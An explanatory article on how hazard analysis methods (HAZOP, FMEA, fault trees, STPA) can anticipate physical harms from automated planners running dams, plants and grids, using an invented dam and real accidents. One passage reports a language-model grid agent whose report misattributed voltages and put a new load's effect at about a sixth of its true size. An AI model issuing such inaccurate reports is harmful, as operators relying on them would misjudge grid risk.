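# Anticipating the physical side effects of automated planners that run infrastructure

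## Side effects, hazards and automated planners

An automated planner is a computer system that works out a sequence of actions for a physical installation, such as a power grid, a dam, a chemical plant or a railway. It selects the sequence that scores best on some objective, usually money, output or energy saved. Utilities have scheduled generators this way for decades. Newer planners learn their behaviour from data or simulation, and some are built on language models. The objective leaves out much of what surrounds the installation, including people, animals, soil and other people's equipment, and a plan that scores well can damage any of these.

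Two professions already try to find such damage in advance. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways a system could hurt someone or break something. Environmental specialists use environmental impact assessment to forecast what a project will do to its surroundings. Both methods developed around designs that people drew up and then changed slowly. A planner can produce a new way of running the same installation every day, and it is not obvious that either method can keep up.

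### An invented dam

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that the owner of a hydroelectric dam lets an automated planner set the daily release schedule. The release is the flow of water through the turbines into the river. The planner may set it anywhere from 50 to 500 cubic metres per second (m³/s), so long as it averages 200 over the day. Each m³/s yields 1 megawatt (MW). Power sells at $100 per megawatt-hour for 8 consecutive hours and at $20 for the other 16. The planner's only objective is to maximize the day's revenue from power.

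Before the planner, the dam's human operators never changed the release by more than 50 m³/s in an hour. At that pace, the river took nine hours to go from its lowest flow to its highest. Nobody wrote the habit down, so whoever configured the planner had no rule to copy.

Changes in the dam's release can cause several kinds of harm. Anglers wading below the dam may drown if the water rises faster than they can reach the bank. Fish can be stranded in the shallows when the level drops quickly. Waterlogged banks may slump once the river falls. The turbines also wear when their load keeps changing, which costs the owner money but doesn't reduce the day's revenue.

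### Side effects, losses, hazards and risk

A side effect is a change that a plan causes but that is not part of its goal. The term is neutral, since many side effects are harmless and a few are welcome. Identifying a side effect requires a baseline, which is how the world would otherwise have been. For the dam, the baseline could be the river as the human operators ran it, or the river with no dam at all. The effects of the same water release may seem mild or drastic depending on which baseline is used.

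A loss is an outcome that people want to avoid. In teaching slides on hazard analysis, Thomas (2013) includes death, injury, property damage, pollution and the failure of a mission. Thomas defines a hazard as a system state that leads to a loss when it combines with the worst conditions in the surroundings. At the dam, the hazard is a release that rises faster than a person can wade ashore, the condition is an angler in midstream, and the loss is the angler's drowning. Separating hazards from conditions is useful because a hazard, as described by VTT, the Finnish research centre, is a state that designers can eliminate or control. The dam's owner controls the release, but nobody controls where anglers stand.

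Risk combines how likely a loss is with how bad it would be. A sudden rise in water level in a gorge that nobody visits carries little risk to people but perhaps a lot to fish. In their survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) give the common definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, which leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable.

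Side effects and hazards only partly overlap. Some hazards, such as a jammed gate, are not caused by a plan, and some side effects, such as a change in the sound of the river, hurt nobody. The difficult cases are hazards that a plan creates as side effects while every component works as its makers intended.

What people knew beforehand also matters. Sometimes they foresee an effect and accept it. The dam's owner, for example, knows that a varying load wears the turbines, estimates the cost of repairs and goes ahead. Sometimes they foresee an effect but misjudge its size, as when a biologist predicts that a few fish will strand and the true number is fifty times higher. People can also miss an effect they could have foreseen. If no one on the project asks who stands in the river, the team may overlook the anglers, although one call to a fishing club would have revealed them. Even diligent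 planners cannot foresee some effects, because no one yet has the relevant knowledge. For example, a species in the river might spawn in response to a feature of the flow that no biologist has discovered.

In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton described this last limit, calling the existing state of knowledge the most obvious obstacle to anticipating consequences correctly, in a passage Chopra quotes in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, names complexity, error and the "imperious immediacy of interests" among the other obstacles on Merton's list. The last of these means that people want a result so badly that they do not look at what else comes with it, and an owner might miss the anglers for this reason.

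Each kind of side effect needs a different remedy. Accepted effects need a debate about the decision and who made it, and misjudged effects need better prediction. Missed effects need a better search, which is what hazard analysis and impact assessment mainly offer. For unforeseeable effects, people can only limit how much a plan may change and watch what happens. After an accident, people tend to dispute whether an effect was missed or unforeseeable, because those responsible have a strong incentive to call it unforeseeable.

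### From plan to moving water

A planner has an objective, a model, constraints and a search. The objective is the number to maximize or minimize. The model predicts what each possible action would do to that number and to the installation. Constraints rule out some plans, and the search goes through the rest and keeps the best one it finds.

Grid operators use this arrangement for economic dispatch, the calculation of how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) lists the physical laws of electric circuits, thermal and voltage limits, security margins and ramp rates among the limits that grid calculations must respect. A ramp rate caps how fast a generator may change its output. The dam operators' limit of 50 m³/s an hour was also a ramp rate, but it existed only as a habit.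 To do its job, the dam planner's model needs a price table and a conversion from water to power, but no representation of the river downstream.

The same four parts are harder to locate in a learned planner. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, usually in a simulator. The reward serves as the objective and the simulator as the model. Most of the search happens during training, so the planner installed at the plant is a trained rule for reacting to sensor readings, with no list of constraints for an engineer to read.

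A plan has physical effects only when a control system carries it out. Suppose the dam planner's schedule raises the release from 200 to 300 m³/s for the coming hour. The plant's control system divides the 300 m³/s among the turbines and sends each turbine a setpoint, the target value that a lower-level controller has to hold. The controller compares the measured flow with the setpoint and opens the turbine's guide vanes until the two agree. Each command to the vanes is a control action. In the general pattern Thomas (2018) describes, feedback from the process updates a process model, which holds the current state of the process and the ways it can change, and a control algorithm uses the model to select the next action.

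A protection layer sits beside the controller. It is an independent device or procedure that stops a hazard from becoming a loss. If a turbine spins too fast, for example, an overspeed trip shuts off its water, whatever the planner or the controller has commanded. The physical process, here the water and the machinery, is at the bottom, and people are higher up. The hierarchy in Thomas (2020) includes operations management and human operators as well as automated controllers. An operator who has a reason to reject the schedule can overrule it if there is time.

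As the command passes down through the layers, none of them checks its effect on the river. The control system confirms that 300 is between 50 and 500. The turbine controller brings the flow to its setpoint, and the overspeed trip responds to shaft speed. No sensor reports where the anglers are, so no process model includes them. Every layer can work correctly while the water rises twice as fast as it did under the operators.

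### What already runs

Heavy industry now uses learned planners. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents control acid gas removal. An amine solvent strips hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of raw natural gas, and steam then drives these gases out of the solvent so the plant can reuse it. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the system, reports that the agents control the process directly and autonomously.

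Yokogawa's engineers built a simulator of the plant, trained the agents on it, and evaluated the agents' reliability and validity. They then connected the agents to the plant's production control system, so that its existing safety functions remained active. The rollout took three phases, each extending the optimisation to more sections until the agents ran the core of the unit. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less amine and steam and about 5 percent less electric power, the process was steadier, and operators intervened manually far less often.

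These are the vendor's own early figures, and Yokogawa was still carrying out a detailed evaluation when it published them. They cover what the buyer wanted to save, and the announcement gives no numbers for emissions or equipment wear, so it is poor evidence about side effects either way. Keeping the old safety functions was sensible, but engineers design such functions around hazards they have already identified, and a new way of running the plant could in principle create others. Yokogawa also defines this class of AI partly by its ability to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not encountered before, and a simulator is least likely to include those situations.

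There are other examples besides Fadhili. Dubai's electricity and water authority runs an AI gas-turbine controller that it developed with Siemens Energy, and the controller raised power output by 28.9 MW, according to TradeArabia's *AI-powered gas turbine controller boosts Dewa power output by 28.9 MW* (2026). Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that American power companies saved $20 million through dispatch optimisation.

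Language-model agents have much less authority over power grids. Such an agent repeatedly takes in the state of its environment, reasons about it in text, acts by calling software tools, and records the result. In most grid research, the language model interprets the request and selects the tools, while conventional solvers do the arithmetic. Rojas and colleagues want to make this division a rule, so that operators see a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it then passed an explicit check.

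Grid operators use the technology cautiously. California's grid operator began piloting a generative AI tool in 2025, which Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025) calls the first AI deployment of its kind by a US grid operator. When staff evaluate a request to take equipment out of service, the tool picks out the relevant documents from among hundreds, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, has a tool that reviews applications to connect new power plants. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), writes that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Poor record-keeping also limits the technology's use. *Utilities turn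 to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

In research, the agents are improving quickly from a low start. Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, built a typical agent in July and gave it tasks at six levels of difficulty. It solved the two easiest levels, on grids of up to 1,000 buses (connection points in the network), but produced nothing on the four harder ones, which all involved working out what happens when a line, a generator or a load drops out. By November a newer version could simulate short circuits on a 10,000-bus grid. Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026), in *AgentiGrid*, ran it 120 times with four different language models, and every session matched the reference results that human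 engineers had prepared. However, the prompt named the fault each time, so the agent was simulating a scenario that a person had already thought of.

In the November experiments, the agent called a conventional optimiser, which found the cheapest way to run the grid. This plan was within every limit, but it put 25 buses close to their voltage limits. After a simulated short circuit, between 32 and 67 buses settled above the limit, by at most 0.044 percent of nominal voltage. The excess was tiny, but it occurred because the cheapest plan left no margin.

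The agent also attributed one bus's voltage to another in two sessions, and its report put the voltage drop caused by a large new load at 0.026 of nominal when the true figure was 0.159. Each voltage was correct by itself, so a check that traced numbers back to the solver would have passed the report, and a reader would have thought the new load's effect was about a sixth of its real size.

### Where the two methods came from

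Hazard analysis began in work on weapons and chemical plants. In 1949 the US military issued a procedure for tracing the effects of component failures. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile devised the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to an accident. In the same decade, the British chemical company ICI developed a way of going through a plant's drawings and asking what each deviation from normal operation would do. Later work, above all by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, turned to accidents in which nothing breaks but the controllers issue the wrong commands. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the practical guide to the resulting method. In all these methods, the analyst asks how the system could get into a state that leads to a loss.

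Environmental impact assessment began as a legal requirement in the US National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The act obliged federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement of environmental effects, and of the alternatives, before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The European Community adopted a similar directive in 1985, and most countries now have some version of the requirement. An assessor compares what would happen with and without a project, and judges whether the difference is significant, meaning large or important enough to count in the decision. A dam is normally assessed before construction, using an assumed pattern of water releases. If the owner later lets an automated planner schedule the releases, that pattern can change without any new construction.

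## Finding hazards by looking for failures and deviations

Engineers do most hazard analysis with three methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team works through a plant's drawings and asks how each flow, level or temperature could depart from its intended value. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component could break and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, chose these three for a review of nuclear control systems because they are standard practice in many industries. All three date from a time when engineers built control systems out of mechanical and electrical parts, and they are awkward to apply to software.

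### How a HAZOP works

The team needs an accurate drawing, normally the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the pipes, vessels, valves and sensors. The team divides the drawing into sections, which process engineers call nodes, and someone who knows the design explains what each node should do, which is its design intent. IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), the international standard for the method, defines design intent as the range of behaviour that the designer wants or has specified. A deviation is a departure from that intent, and a HAZOP is "a deliberate search for deviations from the design intent".

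The team uses guide words to search for deviations. The basic ones are no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than, and others, such as early, late, before and after, cover timing and order. The team leader pairs a guide word with a property of the node, so that "no" and "flow" give "no flow". The team then asks what could cause the deviation, what the consequences would be, and which safeguards already exist. If the safeguards look too weak, the team records an action and the name of the person responsible for it in the minutes. The leader repeats this for each guide word before moving to the next node.

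The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of five to eight, including the engineers who designed the plant and the people who will run it, led by a chair independent of the operator. The team looks for problems and leaves most of the solutions for later. The work is tedious, so the department advises half-day sessions, and a full study often takes weeks.

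The department's worked example is a fictitious unit that distils waste kerosene. Under "high flow", the team finds that a faulty flow controller could flood a pipe and stop the column, and it asks for an independent alarm. Under "reverse flow", it finds a less obvious hazard. When the column cools after a shutdown, it can suck in air through a vent, and the air can form an explosive mixture with kerosene vapour at the next start-up. The team recommends filling the column with nitrogen. The explosive mixture can form without anything breaking, so a guide word can lead people to a hazard in ordinary operation, provided that it prompts them to consider the right deviation.

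### A HAZOP of the dam

For the invented dam, the node is the release into the river. The owner would probably write the design intent as "deliver the scheduled flow, between 50 and 500 m³/s, averaging 200 over the day". A few rows of the minutes might look like this:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The turbines trip and their guide vanes close | The river drains and fish strand | None | Install a bypass valve that opens on a trip |
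| More flow | A gate sticks open | The river rises and anglers may drown | Flow alarm in the control room | Add an independent gate sensor and a siren downstream |
| Less flow | Debris blocks the intake | Lost revenue, and the shallows may dry out | Weekly inspection | Add a low-flow alarm |
| Reverse flow | No credible cause | | | None |
| Flow too early | The planner's clock is an hour fast | The water rises before the time posted on the riverbank | None | Check the clock against a second source |
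| Flow changes too fast | The planner follows the power price | Anglers cannot reach the bank; later, fish strand and banks slump | None | Limit the change per hour |

The last row covers the planner's main hazard and is the easiest to miss. The most profitable schedule releases 500 m³/s for the eight expensive hours and 50 for the other sixteen, which averages exactly 200. Both flows are within the design intent, so the prompt "more flow" leads the team only to the stuck gate. The team reaches the last row only if it treats the rate of change as a property of the flow. The department's sample list has prompts for high, low, zero and reverse flow, but none for how quickly the flow changes. IEC acknowledges that the choice of properties is partly subjective, so the study finds this hazard only if someone in the room thinks of a property that may not be on the list.

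A "more flow" deviation killed two people at Cleveland Dam, near Vancouver, on 1 October 2020. The spillway gate lowered unexpectedly, increasing the flow from 50 to 325 m³/s and raising the river by more than two metres. Metro Vancouver, which owns the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor.

The owner had known about this deviation for years. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* reports that the gate dropped unexpectedly in 2001 and trapped four fishermen, after which the owner replaced the mechanical controls with an automated electronic system. After another unexpected release in 2002, the owner carried out a risk assessment and added sensors and internal alarms. It also considered a public warning system but decided against it because of technical difficulties. The owner had identified the hazard, but the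 safeguards it added were too weak to save anyone. Under the invented dam's written limits, a jump from 50 to 325 m³/s would not count as a deviation.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

For an FMEA, analysts need a list of components and a description of how they work together. They write down each component's failure modes, the distinct ways it can fail. A turbine's guide vanes, for example, can stick open, stick shut or drift away from the commanded position. For each mode, the analysts work out the effect on neighbouring equipment and then on the whole installation, and they rank the results so the worst get attention first. Teikari describes the design of a Korean reactor protection system in which failing to order a needed shutdown had a criticality of 4 and a needless shutdown had a criticality of 3. Many companies also rank by likelihood.

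HAZOP and FMEA complement each other. Pasman and Rogers's *HAZOP* describes the first as covering the behaviour of the process and the second as covering the reliability of the equipment. HAZOP teams have to find a believable cause for each deviation, whereas FMEA analysts work out the consequences of any failure that could happen, without needing to know why it would. This makes FMEA thorough about single failures, but the New South Wales Department of Planning warns that it is poor at finding combinations of failures and that analysts do not usually consider human operators as such.

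FMEA is also harder to apply to software. Engineers can learn how a valve tends to fail from manufacturers' instructions and operating experience, but Teikari notes that the failure modes of software components are generally unknown. An FMEA of the dam planner might include rows for "produces no schedule" and "repeats yesterday's schedule", but it would have no row for "produces the most profitable schedule", because that is the planner's function.

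### Fault trees

A fault tree shows which combinations of events could cause an undesired outcome. The analyst chooses the outcome, called the top event, and asks what would be enough to cause it. An OR gate joins events if any one of them would be enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen together. The analyst then repeats this for each event, stopping at basic events, such as the failure of a single part, that need no further explanation.

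Suppose the invented dam has two level sensors, either of which can open a spillway gate before the reservoir overflows. The top event is "the spillway gate stays shut when the reservoir is full". An OR gate joins two causes, "the spillway gate's motor fails" and "neither sensor gives a signal". Below the second cause, an AND gate joins "sensor A fails" and "sensor B fails".

The tree then gives the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. Here there are two, the motor's failure alone and the sensors' failures together. The number of cut sets grows quickly in larger systems. In Teikari's example, a tank has two pumps, either of which could supply it alone. Each pump can fail in four ways, and any failure of one can coincide with any failure of the other, so there are 16 minimal cut sets. A cut set with a single member is usually the first thing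 to fix, because that one failure is enough to cause the accident.

If the analyst knows how often each basic event occurs, the tree also gives a probability. Suppose each of the dam's sensors has a 0.01 probability of not working when the reservoir is full. If the failures are independent, the probability that both are out is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both at once, such as ice, a lightning strike or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. The probability of a shared failure is a tenth of 0.01, or 0.001. Each sensor's remaining failures have a probability of 0.009, so they coincide with a probability of 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is 0.00108, or about one in 900, almost eleven times the first answer.

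Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Adding a third sensor of the same type would lower the independent estimate to one in a million, but if the shared cause disables all three, the true figure would still be about one in a thousand. The assumed tenth determines nearly the whole result. Analysts seldom have good data for it, because it depends on both the equipment and how people install and maintain it.

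### How separate safeguards fail together

The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri had two systems to prevent its mountaintop reservoir from overfilling. One measured the water level and controlled the pumps. The other, an emergency backup, would shut the plant down if water touched its probes. On 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the reservoir anyway. The water opened a breach about 220 metres wide at the top of the dam, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes, flooding a state park and campground.

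*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) traces the trouble with the main system to a renovation in November 2004, when the owner fitted a new waterproof liner. The pipe holding the water-level instruments was not anchored to the concrete, because the bolts would have pierced the liner. The pipe later came loose, and the instruments read too low. The backup also failed. Employees of the owner told investigators that staff had raised its probes so high that the water never reached them, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007).

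The two systems went into service during the same renovation, and the same company looked after both. An analyst who looked only at the hardware could have treated them as independent, because no shared broken part caused them to fail. A fault tree can include errors in how equipment is installed or looked after if someone thinks to add them. Siemens Power Generation drew fault trees for Taum Sauk that run from "reservoir overfill by pumping water" down to the installation of the level transmitters.

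Cost-cutting can also be the common cause of several failures. In 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) points out that none of the plant's safety devices worked that night, including the gas scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration and alarms. So many failures at once would be extraordinarily unlikely if they were independent, but the company had been cutting maintenance and had switched off the refrigeration to save money. An audit two years earlier had already found safety devices out of service.

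Computer control adds parts that several channels share. The New South Wales Department of Planning gives the example of a single input/output card whose failure cuts off several control and information channels. If the dam's two level sensors report through the same card, the card belongs in the fault tree as a one-member cut set. The department suggests using two independent systems, or direct wiring for the most important circuits.

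### Harm from a system that does as it is told

All three methods assume that harm starts with a failure or a departure from the design intent. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, has HAZOP leaders open by telling the team to assume that "the design is perfect in performing its desired function". The team then looks for ways it could go wrong. Feltoe's reason is that a meeting that starts to debate whether the design will work turns into a design review, and the search for hazards suffers. But this leaves nobody in the meeting with the task of asking whether the desired function is itself dangerous.

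*Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, a 1981 newsletter by Trevor Kletz of ICI, describes a chemical reactor accident that shows the problem. The computer running the reactor was programmed to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault occurred. It had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the flow at its current rate, which was far too low. While the operators checked the gearbox, the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

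Leveson and Stephanopoulos use the same accident to argue that more reliable parts would not have helped, since every component worked as specified. This is slightly overstated, because in Kletz's account the gearbox had plenty of oil and the signal was false, so a measurement had gone wrong. Their main point still holds, because a correct signal would have had the same effect. The danger came from an instruction that was reasonable for most faults at most times but disastrous just after catalyst had been added. They also criticise the many fault trees that contain a box labelled "Software Fails", since most accidents that involve software occur while it is doing what its programmers intended.

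The dam planner is a clearer example because it creates a hazard with every sensor accurate and every gate working. When the price goes up, it raises the release from 50 to 500 m³/s. An FMEA finds no failed component, and a fault tree has no basic event that could be assigned a probability. An analyst could choose "an angler drowns" as the top event and still list only equipment failures as its causes.

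The result of a HAZOP depends on what the team accepts as the design intent. If the team uses the written limits, it will find that the planner never deviates, but if it uses the way the human operators ran the river, it will find deviations every day, and the fast rise will be among the first. The choice of intent matters much as the choice of baseline does in measuring a side effect. The designers of a conventional plant can usually explain what they meant, whereas the planner's owner has written down an objective and a few limits that omit most of what the owner wants, including that nobody drowns.

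### What a well-led team would find

Practitioners have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that the method was sound but the team stopped too early. The team had carried out a HAZOP-type study of the reactor but treated the computer as a black box. Kletz recommended asking exactly what the computer will do for every possible deviation, and considering each fault separately in each operating mode. If the answer is hazardous, the team can change the computer's instructions or add an independent backup.

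The New South Wales Department of Planning advises including experienced operators whenever the plant already exists, so the dam's operators would be in the room. When the leader asked how the release gets from 200 to 300 m³/s, an operator would probably mention that they never change it by more than 50 m³/s in an hour, and someone would ask why. Teams can also apply guide words to a written operating procedure, treating each step as a node. Combining the step "raise the release" with the guide word "too fast" gives the missing row of the table directly. After the line-by-line work, the department has the team review the whole plant using broader prompts, including effluent and noise, which a plant can produce while working perfectly.

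Guide words can also help find hazards from equipment that works as designed. Crawley recalls leading a HAZOP of a fire-water intake in which the team considered what might enter "as well as fire water", and the answer was "a diver". The pump could have sucked someone in even when working properly. The designers fitted a wide, bell-shaped inlet, which slowed the incoming water to half a metre per second, and put bars across it.

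The defenders are probably right about the hypothetical dam, because the river is familiar, the operators still remember how they ran it, and the missing limit is simple to describe. Their argument is weaker where nobody has run the installation the way the planner will, because the reviewers then lack the relevant experience. Asking what the computer will do for every deviation is also much harder with a learned planner than with a short list of programmed instructions, although researchers have adapted HAZOP to machine learning.

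Real studies also often fall short of the ideal. In *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten oil and gas operators in the 1990s and found large differences in how they used the method. They wrote that a study's completeness depends critically on how skilfully the leader and the team interpret the guide words. Some companies paid too little attention to start-up, shutdown and other unusual modes of operation. Feltoe adds that the most common problems are too little time and a design that nobody has properly reviewed beforehand.

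Sometimes companies make changes without any HAZOP study. Only a small minority of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed required one for any change to operating procedures, and several let the project's own manager decide about modifications. A new planner changes no pipes, so a company could easily install it without a HAZOP. The survey also found little evidence that small modifications pose small threats. It covered few companies and is now old, but it also noted that electrical and civil engineers, whose fields include power grids and dams, generally had no technique as rigorous as HAZOP.

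Speed is another obstacle. Pasman and Rogers report that a new HAZOP tends to be required every five years, while the dam planner writes a new schedule every day. Since the late 1980s researchers have tried to automate the method with computer models of how a disturbance spreads through a plant. In tests of one system, reviewers judged only about 10 to 30 percent of its scenarios correct and useful, though other developers claim much better results. Even a perfect tool of this kind would need someone to give it a design intent to compare the plant with, and at the dam that intent would still allow 500 m³/s at any moment.

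## Finding hazards by analysing control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) avoids the trouble HAZOP teams have with design intent. Analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and ask which commands could lead to them, whether or not the designers intended those commands. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and car-making but less so in the process industry, where HAZOP is common.

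### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of how accidents happen. The older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures or deviations, which engineers can break by making parts more reliable or adding barriers. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not enforce a constraint on its behaviour, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. The cause can be a broken valve, but it can also be conflicting commands from two working controllers or an operator's misleading information.

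Leveson and Thomas give an example from the car ferries in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off, so the rental cars disabled themselves during the crossing, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks. Every device had worked, and testing one in a car park would not have revealed the problem, which arose only when the car was on a boat. Engineers call a property emergent if it appears only when parts interact, and in STAMP, safety is an emergent property.

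The controls in STAMP include people and institutions. Managers control operators through procedures and training, and regulators control companies through rules and inspections. Leveson therefore defines risk by how effectively all these controls enforce the constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of a loss, as most engineers do.

### The four steps

In STPA, everyone with a stake in the system first names the losses they will not accept, and the analysts then list the hazards that could lead to them. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, so "aircraft come too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance apart". Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about ten hazards, none of which should name a component. An analyst who writes "brake failure" at this stage may overlook other reasons an aircraft might not stop.

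The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the highest authority at the top and the physical process at the bottom. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback. The diagram shows who can command what, without assuming that the commands are obeyed. The analysts use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. For example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, and for that it needs the wheel speeds. If the diagram has no feedback arrow carrying wheel speeds to the controller, the analysts have found a flaw before considering any accidents.

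Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. A controller can create a hazard by not giving a command, by giving it, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or too late. The second case includes commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. The analysts have to state the context of each unsafe action because almost no command is unsafe in every context; braking, for example, is dangerous during take-off but necessary after landing.

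In the last step, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could happen. The controller may break down, its control algorithm may be wrong for the situation, or another controller may send it an unsafe instruction. Its process model may also be wrong, often because feedback is missing, late or misleading. This happened to the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. The sensors on its legs normally gave false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

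The analysts also consider safe commands that the equipment carries out badly or not at all, such as when an aircraft brakes on a wet runway and its wheels slide. Leveson and Thomas warn against listing isolated causes such as "sensor failure", because that turns the analysis back into an FMEA.

### The dam planner

For the invented dam, a shortened analysis might look like this:

| Step | What the analysts write down |
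|---|---|
| 1. Losses | L1: a person drowns. L2: fish die. |
| 1. Hazards | H1: the river rises faster than a person can wade ashore (L1). H2: the shallows drain while fish or eggs are in them (L2). |
| 2. Control structure | The owner sets the planner's objective and limits. The planner sends a schedule to the plant's control system, which commands the turbines. The planner receives the turbine flow and the power price, but nothing from the river. |
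| 3. Not given | The planner orders no replacement flow when the turbines have tripped (H2). |
| 3. Given | The planner orders 500 m³/s when the release is 50 and people may be in the river (H1). |
| 3. Wrong time or order | The planner raises the release before the warning siren has sounded (H1). |
| 3. Too short or too long | The planner holds the release at 50 m³/s for 16 hours when there are eggs in the shallows (H2). |
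| 4. Scenarios for the order of 500 m³/s | The price rises from $20 to $100, and the objective counts only revenue. The planner's process model has no river in it, because no instrument downstream reports to it. |
| Constraint | The release must not change by more than 50 m³/s in any hour. |
| Feedback requirement | Gauges downstream must report the water level to the planner and the operators. |

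The HAZOP team could easily miss the hazard in the 500 m³/s order because the order is within the written limits. Here the analysts find it by asking when a permitted command would be dangerous. They do not need to think of "rate of change" as a property of the flow, but they must have listed the drowning and the fast rise in the first step.

The owner can use STPA to establish that a rate limit is necessary, but not what the limit should be. Many of the constraints in Leveson and Thomas's examples have "TBD" (to be determined) in place of a number. The dam's figure of 50 comes from the operators' habit, and someone who knows the river would have to measure whether it gives a wader enough time to get out.

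The analysts would also consider how the plant might carry out a safe schedule badly. Suppose the planner raises the release by 50 m³/s an hour, but the plant's control system loses its connection for three hours. When the connection returns, the control system might raise the release by 150 m³/s all at once to catch up. The limit must therefore apply to the actual flow as well as the schedule, and the plant's control system is a better place to enforce it than the planner.

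By the time a downstream gauge registers a fast rise, the water has already left the dam, so the reading is useful only for correcting the next change in the release. The gauges also cannot detect people, so the rate limit has to apply whether or not anyone is in the river.

### The explosion at Shell Moerdijk

On 3 June 2014, a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, after its protection devices had worked as designed. The fullest account is the Dutch Safety Board's report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). Staff had just replaced the catalyst, a bed of pellets containing copper, chromium and barium. They were warming up two reactors by running heated ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, over the pellets. Too little ethylbenzene and nitrogen flowed through the second reactor, so parts of the bed stayed dry.

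At about 90°C the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst and give off heat. The liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry patches grew hotter until another reaction started and produced gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots.

A safety device then trapped the gas. Gas passed through a vessel that separated it from the liquid, then went to the flare to be burned. At 22:16 the liquid in this vessel rose too high, and the device automatically closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. The level soon fell, but the outlet had to be reopened by hand, and this time the operator did not reopen it. The pressure rose slowly for half an hour and then, in the last two minutes, faster than the relief valves could handle. The first high-pressure alarm came 23 seconds before the reactor burst. Debris landed up to 800 metres away,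 and two contractors suffered burns and bruises.

Leveson (2017) applies STAMP to these events in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* and finds that no physical control failed until the reactor and a separation vessel burst. Closing the outlet protected the flare but was an unsafe control action while gas was forming in the reactor. Leveson calls the conflict a seemingly predictable design flaw and asks whether anyone had identified it beforehand.

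The operators' process model was also wrong. They saw levels and flows fluctuate and alarms go off, but they expected this during a start-up. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted the unit after a catalyst change, and the control system, which engineers had set up for normal production, was little help. The design documents specified heating at 30°C an hour, but the work instructions omitted the figure, and the staff settled on 50°C an hour. As with the invented dam, the people or machines controlling the process were not given its safe rate of change.

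The nitrogen flow was missing from the instructions too. The designers had calculated that wetting the pellets required 475 kilograms an hour, and about 240 flowed that evening. After the accident, Shell calculated that the flow should have been about 1,700, so an operator who followed the design would still have used far too little.

### The assumption that had expired

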